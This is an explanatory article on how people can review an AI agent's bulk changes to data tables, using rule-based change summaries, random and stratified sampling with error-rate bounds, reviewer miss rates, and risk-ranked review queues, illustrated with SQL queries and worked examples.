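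1. It fits a regression to all rows, which means it finds the straight line that best predicts the new bonus from the old one.
2. It measures each row's distance from the line and clusters rows with similar distances, looking for groups that the condition columns can describe.
3. It fits a separate line within each group. This line is the group's formula.
4. It repeats this for other combinations of columns, scores each resulting summary and ranks them.

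With three condition columns and two formula columns, there are 7 × 3 = 21 combinations to try.

For the nine employees, the line in step 1 is:

new bonus ≈ 1.156 × old bonus − 1,342

Tom and Lucy are $402 above this line and Amber is $286 above it. Bob is $309 below it, Cathy $374 and James $530. If ChARLES sorted people into three groups by distance alone, it would put Bob, who got an extra $2,250, with Cathy and James, who got nothing. The grouping must therefore depend heavily on the condition columns, but He and colleagues don't explain how the 2024 version combines them with the distances.

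The version published as *ChARLES* (He, Meliou and Fariha, 2025) replaces the clusters with linear model trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions with a formula at the end of each branch. For the bonuses, the questions are, in order, whether the employee has a PhD, has an MS, and has served less than three years. The program picks each question by how much it improves the fit one level down, so it can miss a question that only improves the fit further down. To compensate, ChARLES builds many trees from random selections of columns and by default shows the ten highest-scoring summaries.

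### The trade-off between accuracy and readability

Both versions use the same score:

score = α × accuracy + (1 − α) × interpretability

To measure accuracy, ChARLES applies the rules to the old table and adds up the absolute differences between the predicted and actual new values. A smaller total means higher accuracy. The total is zero for the three rules and $5,180 for the 6% summary, or about $576 per employee.

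A summary scores higher on interpretability if it has few rules, simple conditions and formulas, conditions that cover many rows, and "normal" numbers, such as a raise of 5% instead of 2.479%.

The user sets α between 0 and 1, and the default of 0.5 gives accuracy and interpretability equal weight. In the demonstration, the three rules come first with a score of 89%. If their accuracy counts as 100%, their interpretability must be 78%. Suppose the 6% summary had an accuracy of 60% and an interpretability of 98% (both figures are invented):

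| α | Score of the three rules | Score of "about 6%" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

A reviewer who lowered α to get something easier to read would see the misleading summary first.

### Checking the rules against the instruction

Suppose a company has 9,000 employees in the same proportions and tells an agent to apply the three rules. The agent adds the flat $1,000 before the 5% raise instead of after it, so Anne gets $25,200. A row-level diff shows her bonus changing from $23,000 to $25,200, which looks reasonable. Written as a rule, the agent's change is 1.05 × old bonus + 1,050, and a reviewer who has the instruction can see that 1,050 should be 1,000.

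Mistakes on a few rows are harder to see in a summary. Suppose the agent gets the formulas right but skips 50 people with a PhD and gives 30 long-serving people with an MS the PhD formula. With these 80 errors, the three rules would be off by only about $13 per employee on average, so they would still fit far better than "about 6%". An extra rule for the 30 people would make the summary longer and cover only 0.3% of the staff, which would lower its score. The top-ranked summary would therefore probably omit the errors.

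ChARLES displays how many rows each rule covers and how accurate its formula is. The reviewer also needs the rows that no rule fits, which a query can list:

```sql
SELECT a.id, a.degree, a.years, a.bonus AS old_bonus, b.bonus AS new_bonus
FROM staff_before a
JOIN staff_agent b ON b.id = a.id
WHERE b.bonus IS DISTINCT FROM CASE
  WHEN a.degree = 'PhD' THEN a.bonus * 1.05 + 1000
  WHEN a.degree = 'MS' AND a.years >= 3 THEN a.bonus * 1.04 + 800
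  WHEN a.degree = 'MS' THEN a.bonus * 1.03 + 400
  ELSE a.bonus END;
```

| Group | Employees | Fit the rule | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhD | 3,000 | 2,950 | 50 |
| MS, at least three years | 3,000 | 2,970 | 30 |
| MS, less than three years | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Everyone else | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 |

At five seconds a row, the 80 exceptions take less than seven minutes to read, while the 6,950 changed rows would take almost ten hours. The list also includes the 50 missed rows, because the rule predicts a raise that those people didn't get.

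The query needs exact formulas, and a regression may not supply them. If the 50 skipped people are spread evenly across the pay range, their unchanged bonuses pull the fitted line down to about 1.049 × old bonus + 983. No bonus matches that formula exactly. The reviewer has to guess that the intended numbers were 1.05 and 1,000, and can test the guess by counting exceptions. If the guess is right, 50 of the 3,000 people with a PhD will be exceptions, but if the agent used 1,050, all 3,000 will be. The check matters because ChARLES's preference for normal numbers could favour a summary with 1,000 even when the true figure is 1,050.

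A looser rule can still find exceptions when nobody knows the exact formula. *Data Profiling for Change Rules* (2026) proposes rules that link the size of a change in one column to the size of a change in another. In its medical example, if the red blood cell count differs by 0 to 2 between consecutive rows, haemoglobin should differ by 0.2 to 0.9. These rules compare neighbouring rows rather than two versions of a table, but a reviewer could adapt the idea by asking for every bonus that rose by more than 10%.

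The query finds the right exceptions only if its conditions put each row in the right group. If the agent skipped the 50 people because their degree reads "Ph.D." instead of "PhD", the query groups them with everyone else, whose rule is no raise, so they don't show up as exceptions. An error that the agent makes on every row of a group doesn't show up either once ChARLES has turned it into a rule, so a reviewer can catch it only by reading the rule.

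### Rules that fit for the wrong reason

Different rules can also explain the same change. In the nine-employee table, everyone with a PhD earns at least $210,000 and nobody else earns more than $160,000, so "salary above $200,000" selects the same people as "has a PhD". A company that meant to reward education would accept only the PhD rule. For people with an MS, a threshold of two, three or four years of service would work equally well. Allen is the only person in his group, so a flat $790 explains his raise as well as 3% plus $400.

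A larger table rules out more of these coincidences, but not all of them. Explain-Da-V, an earlier system, had to explain a new column in a table of basketball players. The column marked a "double-double", which means ten or more in two statistics, such as points and assists. Its rule was "more than 10 assists". Every player in the data with more than 10 assists also had more than 10 points, so the rule had no exceptions that could alert a reviewer.

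He and colleagues acknowledge that a summary may differ from the real reason for a change, and suggest using summaries to form hypotheses. ChARLES explains only numeric columns and assumes that nobody inserted or deleted rows. Neither version of the demonstration paper includes a user study, so there is no evidence yet that people catch more errors with ChARLES.

### Explain-Da-V and changes of format

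Explain-Da-V, described in *Explaining Dataset Changes for Semantic Data Versioning with Explain-Da-V* (Shraga and Miller, 2023), covers more kinds of change. It explains added and removed columns and rows, and treats a modified column as a removal followed by an addition. In a table of films, for example, it can infer that a new column is the running time divided by 60, that another contains the age rating from the brackets in the title, and that a film was removed because its running time was missing.

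For a new column, it looks for existing columns that determine the new values. It then searches for a rule, using regression for numbers, decision trees for categories, and combinations of operations such as splitting and deleting for text. It keeps the rule with the highest validity, which is the share of values the rule reproduces exactly, and chooses the simpler rule if there is a tie. If it finds no rule, it labels the change "idiopathic", or unexplained, so reviewers can see which changes still need a closer look.

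Shraga and Miller tested the system on 1,702 changes to five well-known datasets. They set aside 20% of each dataset and made the same changes there, to see whether the rules also held on other rows.

| Dataset | Validity, best rival | Validity, Explain-Da-V | Validity on the other rows | Share of rules with no exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 64% |
| Basketball players | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 89% |
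| Wine reviews | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 76% |
| Iris flowers | 0.26 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 88% |
| Titanic passengers | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 79% |

Explain-Da-V's large lead comes partly from the choice of test. Shraga and Miller made these changes themselves and included many numeric ones, which the rivals handle badly. On a collection of real data pipelines from other researchers, Explain-Da-V scored 0.82 and the best rival 0.78. Text was also harder than numbers in four of the five datasets, with a validity of only 0.58 for the wine reviews.

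In one failure on the films, Explain-Da-V tried to explain a column with the number of genres by predicting it from the film's rating, with a validity of 0.65. The right answer was to count the commas in the genre column and add one, but the system couldn't combine those two steps. A reviewer could easily spot this failure from the odd rule and the long list of exceptions.

Explain-Da-V can't replace ChARLES, though. According to He and colleagues, it can't find the three bonus rules because it doesn't support separate linear formulas for separate groups. Esmailoghli and Weidlich (2025), in *The Past Still Matters*, say it is too slow for very large collections of tables and treats each pair of versions in isolation. Speed should matter less for a single approval, since an explanation took 2.4 seconds on average. The second limitation matters if an agent edits a column several times, because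 one rule from the first version to the last may not describe any step the agent took.

### Descriptions by language models

Recent systems use language models to put changes into words. SmartDiff, a commercial tool, groups similar differences and uses a model to label each group. In one test, it sorted 9,986 differences in a table of a million rows into 13 groups, each with sample rows. *Illuminating Patterns of Divergence* (Poduri and Tailor, 2025) reports a macro-F1 of 0.89 for the labels, compared with 0.68 for fixed rules without a model. Macro-F1 combines the share of assigned labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the system finds, and gives each type of label equal weight.

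Poduri and Tailor work for the company that makes SmartDiff, and much of the test data was synthetic. The time savings they report are also hard to believe. They say SmartDiff finds the cause of a problem in 12 minutes, compared with 48 minutes by hand and 10 hours with other automated tools. Even a correct label may not help much. The label for remapped categories, for example, would be correct for all 8,000 changed country codes, so it wouldn't distinguish the 360 Georgia rows from the rest.

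Dhanda (2025), in *Multi-Dimensional Summarization Agents with Context-Aware Reasoning over Enterprise Tables*, measured whether a model wrote true sentences when summarising monthly changes in retail data, such as revenue falling by 64% while the number of units sold rose by 20%.

| Method | Statements that match the data | Key changes mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Model with the raw table | 43% | 0% |
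| Fixed sentences with computed figures | 69% | 20% |
| Full system without computed differences | 71% | 25% |
| Full system | 83% | 60% |

This supports computing the differences before a model describes them. About one statement in six was wrong at 83%, a figure Dhanda calls "nearly perfect", and the summaries left out 40% of the key changes. The model was Amazon's small Nova Micro, so current models would probably do better. The measure may also be unreliable, because fixed sentences with computed figures should have matched the data nearly every time.

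Other evaluations don't check the facts at all. *SODBench* (Indika and Molybog, 2025) had five models describe spreadsheet operations from the code and scored the descriptions by how much their wording overlapped with a reference text. If the correct description were "5% plus $1,000", one that said "5% plus $10,000" would score almost as well.

A model's output is easier to check when it is a formula or program instead of a sentence. TabulaX, by Dargahi Nobari and Rafiei (2024), gives a model pairs of old and new values and asks for a function that turns the old values into the new ones. It handles text as well as numbers, so it could in principle describe the doubled first names from Folsom's example, which ChARLES can't. Dargahi Nobari and Rafiei also suggest using deviations from the function to detect anomalies. The database can run the function on every old value and list the rows where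 the result differs from what the agent wrote. For country codes, however, the function would have to be a lookup table with a line for each spelling, including "Georgia → GE", so it would hardly be shorter than the transition table.

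## How many changed rows to read in a random sample

Rules and transition tables can't reveal scattered errors, such as the wrong code for the customer in Kinshasa, so someone has to read individual rows. The arithmetic that manufacturers have long used to judge large batches from small samples also works for a data diff.

### Accepting or rejecting a batch

In acceptance sampling, an inspector draws n items at random from a batch and accepts the batch if at most c of them are defective. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?* gives the example of bullets in the Second World War. Testing every bullet would have left none to ship, but without any testing, bullets might have failed in battle. The method is used to decide whether to accept a batch, not to estimate its quality.

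If a share p of a large batch is defective, the chance of accepting it is:

P(accept) = Σ (from d = 0 to c) of n! / (d! (n − d)!) × pᵈ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵈ

Each term is the chance of drawing exactly d defective items. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* works through a plan with n = 52 and c = 3. The agent got 400 of the 8,000 country codes wrong, or 5%, and a reviewer who used this plan would accept them 74% of the time. Here is how it compares with two other plans:

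| Plan | Accepted if 40 rows are wrong (0.5%) | Accepted if 80 rows are wrong (1%) | Accepted if 400 rows are wrong (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read 52 rows, allow 3 errors | over 99% | over 99% | 74% |
| Read 60 rows, allow none | 74% | 55% | 5% |
| Read 132 rows, allow 3 errors | over 99% | 96% | 10% |

The current international standard for such plans is ISO 2859-1 (*Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes*, Part 1, 2026), and its scope includes "data or records". However, ISO intends it for a continuing series of batches from one producer and one process, with inspection that becomes stricter after bad results and lighter after good ones. A company whose agent does the same job every night could use it, though a new model or prompt arguably counts as a new process.

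ISO 2859-2 (*Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes*, part 2, 2020) suits a one-off change better because it covers isolated batches. The user picks an error rate that would be unacceptable, and the chance of accepting a batch that bad is usually below 10%. The 132-row plan above keeps that chance below 10% for an error rate of 5%. Vandenbemden (2026) reports that ISO's editors introduced several errors into the final draft of part 1, so companies that buy it for its tables should check for corrections.

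Reviewers can often stop early if they check items one at a time and decide as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, simulated this on datasets with known labelling errors. They designed the test to accept datasets with a 1% error rate and reject those with a 3% error rate. For a dataset with errors in 6.4% of its sentences, checking one at a time needed 92 sentences on average, compared with 585 for a fixed sample. For film reviews with a 2% error rate, between the two limits, it needed 462 reviews on average instead of 682.

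Unlike a bullet manufacturer, an agent can produce a new batch in minutes. If it resubmitted the same faulty codes ten times and the reviewer read a fresh sample of 60 rows each time, there would be about a 37% chance that at least one sample contained no errors. After a rejection, the reviewer should therefore ask what the agent has changed before drawing another sample.

The other is that an inspector learns little from one defective bullet about which others are defective, while a reviewer can use one Georgia row to find the other 359. Merely counting that row as one of three permitted errors would waste this information. A reviewer of a data diff should investigate every error in the sample, so the chance that the sample contains at least one error matters most.

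### The chance of seeing at least one error

Suppose K of the N changed rows contain a certain kind of error. The chance that a random sample of n rows includes at least one of them is:

P = 1 − (N − K)/N × (N − K − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − K − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)

Each fraction is the chance that the next row is free of the error, given that all the rows before it were. For the 360 Georgia rows and a sample of 60, this gives:

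1 − 7,640/8,000 × 7,639/7,999 × … × 7,581/7,941 ≈ 94%

This is the exact formula for a single batch of known size, which SAS's *Types of Sampling Plans* calls Type A sampling. NIST's formula is an approximation that works when the sample is a small part of the batch. The exact one gives these results:

| Rows read | At least one Georgia row | At least one of the 40 scattered errors | One particular row | Time at 30 seconds a row |
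|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 94% | 26% | 0.75% | 30 minutes |
| 300 | over 99% | 78% | 3.75% | 2.5 hours |
| 576 | over 99% | 95% | 7.2% | 4.8 hours |
| 7,600 | 100% | 100% | 95% | 63 hours |

A reviewer will probably find the systematic error within half an hour of reading, but finding the scattered errors takes far longer. A sample of 576 rows contains about three scattered errors on average, which leaves about 37 in the data.

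The formula requires a truly random sample, so the first 60 lines of a diff won't do. In PostgreSQL, the reviewer can draw the rows from the two copies of the table:

```sql
SELECT a.id, b.country AS old_country, a.country AS new_country, a.city
FROM customers_before b
JOIN customers_agent a ON a.id = b.id
WHERE b.country IS DISTINCT FROM a.country
ORDER BY random()
LIMIT 60;
```

If the agent changed several columns, the reviewer should sample whole rows instead of single values, because mistakes in the same row often occur together. Klie and colleagues likewise recommend sampling whole sentences when labels within a sentence depend on each other.

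### Sampling to save computing time

The query above compares all 200,000 customers and then picks 60 changed rows for a person to read. The sampling option in Datafold's commercial tool instead reduces the number of rows compared. Gunn and Ko (2024) report in *Best practices for data diffing with a shift-left approach* that sampling cut one comparison of a million rows and 29 columns from 40 minutes to just over two.

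Datafold's sampling is off by default, according to *Creating a new data diff*, and Datafold turns it off for tables below a certain size. Users can choose a percentage of rows, a maximum number of rows, or a tolerance from which Datafold calculates the sample size. The default tolerance of 0.1% with 99% confidence refers to problems with primary keys, such as duplicates or keys that exist in only one table, so it doesn't limit the share of wrong values in other columns, such as country codes.

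Datafold's *Best Practices* points out that if 10% of the sampled rows differ, a similar share of the whole table probably does too. This is good enough for estimating how much changed, but an approver also needs to rule out small, unexpected changes. Suppose the agent had deleted five customers by accident. A comparison of 10% of the rows would miss all five 59% of the time:

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

A full comparison would list all five under deletions. Datafold says that sampling is less suitable for auditing every changed value, and calls that need "rare in practice", but it is normal for someone approving an agent's changes. The database should compare every row, with sampling used only to choose which changed rows the person reads. Datafold's "Materialize full diff result" setting is easy to misread because it saves every difference Datafold finds but does not turn sampling off.

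### What a clean sample allows an approver to claim

Suppose a reviewer reads n random rows and finds no errors. If a share p of all changed rows were wrong, the chance of such a clean sample would be about (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest error rate that still fits the result reasonably well is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

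p ≈ 3/n

If a random sample contains no errors, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is about 3 divided by the number of rows read. This is called the rule of three. The limit is 5% after 60 clean rows, or 400 of the 8,000 changes, and 1% after 300 clean rows, or 80 changes. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have seen no complications in a series of operations, and gives it as valid for more than 30 patients.

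An approver who read 300 rows could honestly write: "I compared 300 randomly chosen changes with the customers' addresses and found no errors. If more than 80 of the 8,000 changes were wrong, a sample of this size would include a wrong one at least 95% of the time." The approver could not claim that the full set of changes has a 95% chance of being free of errors, or that the agent left nothing out.

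The rule also doesn't account for how much harm an error does. Suppose one of the 40 scattered errors is in the record of the company's largest customer and sends a delivery worth $2 million to the wrong country, while the other 39 only misdirect a newsletter. The sample of 300 has a 3.75% chance of including that customer, the same as for any other changed row. An error rate below 1% would be excellent for the newsletters but wouldn't rule out the delivery error. Someone should check the largest customers separately, whatever the sample shows.

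### Reviewers who miss errors in the rows they read

The calculations so far assume that the reviewer recognises every wrong row in the sample. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* raises the same issue in medicine, where a finding of zero side effects means little until one knows how thoroughly the researchers looked. If a reviewer recognises a share s of the errors, each row leads to a detected error with probability s × p instead of p. The limit after a clean sample becomes:

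p ≈ 3 / (s × n)

If a reviewer notices 40% of the wrong rows they read, close to the rate measured in some of the experiments with AI agents, finding no errors in a sample of 300 rows puts the error rate below 2.5% instead of 1%. In a change of 8,000 rows, up to 200 could then be wrong instead of 80.

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, make this adjustment when planning how many records of AI agents' test runs to check for flaws. To rule out an error rate of 5% when they find no flaws, they need about 75 records if reviewers recognise 80% of flaws and about 120 if a reviewer recognises half. The same reasoning applies to the scattered errors:

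| Share of errors recognised | Rows to rule out a 5% error rate | Rows for a 95% chance of catching a scattered error |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 59 | 576 |
| 80% | about 75 | about 720 |
| 50% | about 120 | about 1,150 |
| 40% | about 150 | about 1,440 |

Reviewers can also reject correct rows. If f is the share of correct rows that a reviewer marks as wrong, the share of all rows marked as wrong is:

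m = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the corrected error rate:

p = (m − f) / (s − f)

For example, if 5% of the agent's changes are wrong, a reviewer who recognises 40% of errors and wrongly marks 1% of correct rows would mark 2.95% of the changes as wrong. The formula converts this 2.95% back to the true rate of 5%. According to *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), if nobody knows how reliable the reviewer is, one judgment per item is generally not enough to determine the true rate. The company then needs to get a second opinion on some rows or plant errors to measure how many the reviewer misses.

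More reading does not compensate for missing knowledge, however. The table assumes that the reviewer has a fresh chance of recognising each error. That may be roughly true of scattered errors, but someone who doesn't realise that "Georgia" could mean the US state will probably approve every Georgia row. Suppose 40% of reviewers would recognise the problem when they saw it. With a fresh chance on each row, a sample of 60 would expose it 66% of the time. If it depends on who is reading, the figure is much lower:

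0.94 × 0.4 ≈ 38%

Doubling the sample to 120 rows would raise this only to about 40%, and no larger sample could raise it further. Adding a second reviewer who knows the customers would help more than reading another thousand rows.

Another option is to hide the agent's answer. *Governance by Evidence* (2025) had a person check 1,000 of 19,405 automatically labelled publications without seeing the AI's labels or reasons. A reviewer of country codes could choose a code from the old value and the address, then compare it with the agent's. This takes longer per row, but the reviewer has to work out where a customer in Atlanta lives instead of deciding whether GE looks plausible.

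### Sampling by kind of change

A simple random sample consists mostly of common changes, such as "Deutschland" to DE. Stratified sampling divides the rows into groups, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. The reviewer can use the transition table to form the strata, grouping changes by how many rows share the same pair of old and new values.

Suppose the reviewer has two hours, enough for 240 rows at 30 seconds each, and most of the scattered errors are in rare spellings:

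| Rows that share the pair | Changed rows | Scattered errors | Proportional sample | Sample with more rare pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 or more | 6,200 | 4 | 186 | 60 |
| 10 to 99 | 1,200 | 8 | 36 | 60 |
| Fewer than 10 | 600 | 28 | 18 | 120 |
| Total | 8,000 | 40 | 240 | 240 |

The proportional sample takes 3% of every group, so the groups keep the same proportions as in the whole change. *Governance by Evidence* allocated its audit this way. Here the sample would contain 1.2 scattered errors on average, with a 71% chance of at least one. The sample with more rare pairs would contain about six, and almost certainly at least one. It would still have a 97% chance of including a Georgia row, which belongs to the most common group.

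The gain depends on the errors being where the reviewer expects them. If all 40 errors were among the common spellings, the proportional sample would still contain 1.2 of them on average, but the other sample would contain only about 0.4.

Unequal samples also distort the overall error rate unless the reviewer weights the results. Each row read from the common group represents 6,200 / 60 ≈ 103 changed rows, each row from the middle group represents 20, and each rare row represents 5. Suppose the reviewer finds three errors in the common group, none in the middle group and six among the rare pairs. The estimated total is:

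3 × 6,200/60 + 0 × 20 + 6 × 5 = 340

This is 4.25% of the changes, reasonably close to the true 5%. Without weighting, dividing nine errors by 240 rows would give 3.75%. Mohl and colleagues used the same weighting after deliberately checking a larger share of the records that their software had flagged.

### Sampling the unchanged rows

A sample of changed rows can't include rows that the agent should have changed but didn't, so the reviewer needs a separate sample from the 192,000 unchanged rows. *TensorBound* (2026), a study of bugs in AI software, checked its selection of bug reports this way. Two people independently read 600 of the records that the initial filter had excluded and found four that belonged in the study. The filter was right about 99.33% of the 600 and, with 95% confidence, at least 98.53% of all excluded records.

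That is a good result for a filter, but a small share of a large group can still be many rows. If four out of 600 sampled unchanged customers had the wrong country, the estimate for the whole table would be 1,280 missed rows. Even if none of the 600 were wrong, the upper limit would be about 960.

The example has 150 missed rows, or 0.08% of the unchanged rows. A sample of 600 would include at least one of them 37% of the time. For a 95% chance, the reviewer would have to read about 3,800 rows, which takes more than five hours at five seconds each. A query for leftover free text finds all 150 in seconds, so the reviewer should run that first and then use the sample to look for mistakes that the query can't detect.

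Suppose there were another 30 missed rows of that kind, where customers had typed a US state abbreviation that is also a country code: GA (Georgia or Gabon), CO (Colorado or Colombia), PA (Pennsylvania or Panama) or IL (Illinois or Israel). A random sample of 300 from all the unchanged rows would have only a 5% chance of including at least one of the 30. If 3,000 unchanged rows have one of these four codes, and the reviewer draws the 300 from those, the chance rises to 96%. Reading 300 rows at five seconds each takes 25 minutes.

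## Choosing which changes people check first

Sampling the ambiguous codes GA, CO, PA and IL works because someone already suspects them. Software can also try to predict which changes most need a person's attention and show those first.

Order matters because people don't give every item in a long list equal attention. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and Çalikli, 2022) tested this in a code review experiment by moving a file with a defect from first place to last. The move cut the odds that a reviewer found one type of defect by 64%, but made no difference for another type. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) found a weaker pattern in the history of 330,343 code changes. Of the files in first place, 56.7% later appeared in a bug fix, compared with 61.5% of those in thirtieth place. A data diff sorted by id would put the newest customers last, regardless of how risky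 their rows are.

### Guided Data Repair

Yakout, Elmagarmid and colleagues (2011), in *Guided Data Repair*, worked on a similar problem, in which a program suggests thousands of corrections to a table and a person has time to check only some of them. Their system uses rules about the data, such as "zip code 46360 belongs to Michigan City, Indiana", and works in a loop:

1. It finds the rows that break a rule and suggests new values for them.
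2. It groups suggestions that put the same value in the same column, such as every row whose city would become Michigan City.
3. It ranks the groups by how much a person's answers should improve the data.
4. The person picks a group near the top and answers some of its suggestions. They can confirm a new value, reject it or keep the old one.
5. A model learns from the answers and predicts the rest. Once the person is satisfied with its predictions, it decides the remaining suggestions in the group.
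6. The system applies the accepted changes, looks again for broken rules and returns to step 3.

The ranking formula estimates the gain from a group:

gain = Σ (over rules i) wᵢ × Σ (over suggestions j in the group) pⱼ × (Vᵢ − Vᵢⱼ) / Sᵢⱼ

Here wᵢ is the weight of rule i, which in the experiments was the share of rows the rule covers, and pⱼ is the estimated chance that suggestion j is right. Vᵢ is the current number of violations of rule i, Vᵢⱼ is the number after applying suggestion j, and Sᵢⱼ is the number of rows that would then satisfy the rule.

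In Yakout and colleagues' example, four of eight customers have the zip code 46360, and all four rows break the rule. Three suggestions would change the city to Michigan City, with estimated chances of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 of being right. Each would reduce the violations from four to three and leave one row that satisfies the rule:

4/8 × (0.9 × 1/1 + 0.6 × 1/1 + 0.6 × 1/1) = 1.05

The gain rises with the chance that the suggestions are right, so the system favours groups that are probably correct. This makes sense for repairs, because the data improves each time someone confirms a good one. A person approving an agent's finished change needs a different order, because the merge will apply every row anyway and the review only helps if it finds the wrong ones. A simple alternative is to rank groups by the number of wrong rows they probably contain. The chances of error here are invented:

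| Change | Rows | Estimated chance of error | Expected wrong rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia → GE | 360 | 10% | 36 |
| Congo → CG | 9 | 50% | 4.5 |
| Deutschland → DE | 1,420 | 0.1% | 1.4 |

This order depends on a person or program knowing that "Georgia" is ambiguous. If Georgia's estimated error rate were also 0.1%, its expected number of wrong rows would be 0.4, and it would drop to the bottom.

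Guided Data Repair would also lack this information at the start. Before it has any answers from reviewers, it estimates the chance that a suggestion is right from how similarly the old and new values are spelled. Ignoring capitals, "Georgia" and GE score 0.29, while "Deutschland" and DE score 0.18, so it would rate the wrong change to GE as more likely to be right than the correct change to DE.

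### Learning from the reviewer's answers

For each column, Guided Data Repair trains a random forest, a set of decision trees that are each trained on a different random part of the answers. The inputs to each tree are the whole original row, the suggested value and how similar that value is to the old one. Each tree predicts whether to confirm the suggestion, reject it or keep the old value, and the forest uses the most common prediction.

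Within a group, the system first shows the suggestions on which the trees disagree most, because answers to those should teach it the most. It measures disagreement as:

uncertainty = −Σ f × log₃ f

where f is the share of trees that chose each answer. The result is 0 if all the trees agree and 1 if they split evenly between the three answers. If three of five trees vote to confirm, one to reject and one to keep the old value, the uncertainty is 0.86. With a split of four to one it is about 0.45, so that suggestion would come later.

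This could work well for the Georgia rows. If the reviewer rejected GE for a few customers in Atlanta and Savannah, the trees could learn to reject it for others in the same cities. But the reviewer first has to see such a row and recognise the error. If every tree votes to confirm GE, the uncertainty is 0 and the Georgia rows appear at the end of their group.

The system also asks for fewer answers in groups with a high estimated gain, on the assumption that most of their suggestions are right:

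answers required = rows that broke a rule at the start × (1 − gain / highest gain)

Taken literally, this requires no answers for the top group, so an agent's most confident and most frequent changes would get the least checking.

### Data quality after 1,000 answers

Yakout and colleagues tested the system on two tables:

| | Hospital visits | Census records |
|---|---|---|
| Rows | About 20,000 | About 23,000 |
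| Source of errors | Real mistakes from 74 hospitals | Random changes by the researchers |
| Rows that broke a rule at the start | 6,000 | 3,000 |
| Improvement after about 1,000 answers | About 90% | About 94% |

The researchers measured quality by how well the table satisfied the rules, relative to a correct version. For the hospital data, they made that version by hand, using websites that look up addresses and zip codes.

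The system needed only about 600 answers for the hospital data and 300 for the census data to match a fully automatic repair method. A version that learned from answers but didn't group or rank the suggestions kept up on the hospital data until the improvement reached about 70%, and then fell behind. Without the learning step, quality rose more slowly but could reach 100%, because the user checked every suggestion.

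The researchers simulated the user in these tests with answers from the correct table, so every answer was right. A person who took 30 seconds per answer would need more than eight hours to give 1,000 answers. A person could also make mistakes, and a reviewer who mistook "Georgia" for the country would teach the model to accept GE.

Learning also worked less well on the census data, where the errors were random and so had fewer patterns to learn. Scattered errors in an agent's change would be hard to learn for the same reason. The rules seem to have missed many errors too. The researchers altered 30% of the census rows, or about 6,900, but only about 3,000 rows broke a rule. The 94% improvement is weak evidence about the errors that no rule detected.

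*Query-Guided Analysis and Mitigation of Data Verification Errors (Extended Version)* (Schreiber and Amsterdamer, 2026) presents a method that allows for mistakes by the person checking. It gives each "correct" or "incorrect" label its own probability of being wrong, then selects a limited number of rows to recheck, choosing those that matter most to the results of a particular query. For example, a database may list ten companies that someone founded. If one entry is almost certainly right, rechecking the other nine is very unlikely to change whether that person counts as a founder.

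A company could use this idea to recheck the countries that affect a tax report or the next deliveries. But the current version doesn't handle totals, so it can't prioritise rows by their effect on the number of customers per country. It also assumes that errors in checking are independent, which is false if one reviewer misunderstands all 360 Georgia rows in the same way.

In some newer research, such as *TabClean* (2026), a language model writes a program that makes the repairs. A reviewer can then read the program as well as the changes it makes.

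### Meta's extra reviewer for risky code

Meta ranks code changes by a risk score, which predicts how likely a change is to cause a serious incident in production. It trained its models on past changes that did and didn't cause such incidents. In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) tested two of these models on historical data. A regression used about a dozen facts, such as the author's experience and earlier incidents in the same file, and a language model used the change's title, test plan and code.

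| Riskiest changes flagged | Incidents caught by the regression | Incidents caught by the language model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% |
| 10% | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| 50% | 84.6% | 88.8% |

Flagging 5% of changes at random would catch about 5% of incidents, so the language model caught roughly five times as many. Nearly three quarters of incidents still came from changes outside the 5% it rated riskiest. The score may have improved since then. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which flagging 10% of changes with the score catches 60% of incidents.

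*Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues) tested whether extra attention to the riskiest 5% of changes improves review. Its Risky Diff Reviewer assigns an additional reviewer to each risky change. If the change's author tries to merge it without that reviewer's approval or another way of resolving the risk, they see a warning, but they can still go ahead after giving a reason.

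The randomized trial lasted five weeks and covered 15,794 code changes, of which 7,813 got the new procedure and 7,981 the usual one. It had these effects:

| Measure | Relative change |
|---|---|
| Share of changes whose final version fell below the risk threshold | +9.56% |
| Share of changes the author abandoned | +13.09% |
| Comments from reviewers | +6.18% |
| Time reviewers actively spent on the change | +0.97% |
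| Time from publishing the change to merging it | +0.45% |

All of these figures are relative. For example, if 20% of risky changes fell below the threshold under the usual procedure, the new procedure would raise that share to about 21.9%, not 29.56%. Paraspatki and colleagues don't report the actual shares. In their summary, they call the 0.45% an increase in "reviewing time", but it includes the time authors spend revising and testing their changes.

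The trial did not measure defects or incidents. A lower risk score may mean that the author made the code safer, but the score is only a prediction. The model's input also includes the title and test plan, so rewording those could in principle lower the score without changing the code. The rise in abandoned changes is hard to interpret, since some of them may have been harmless.

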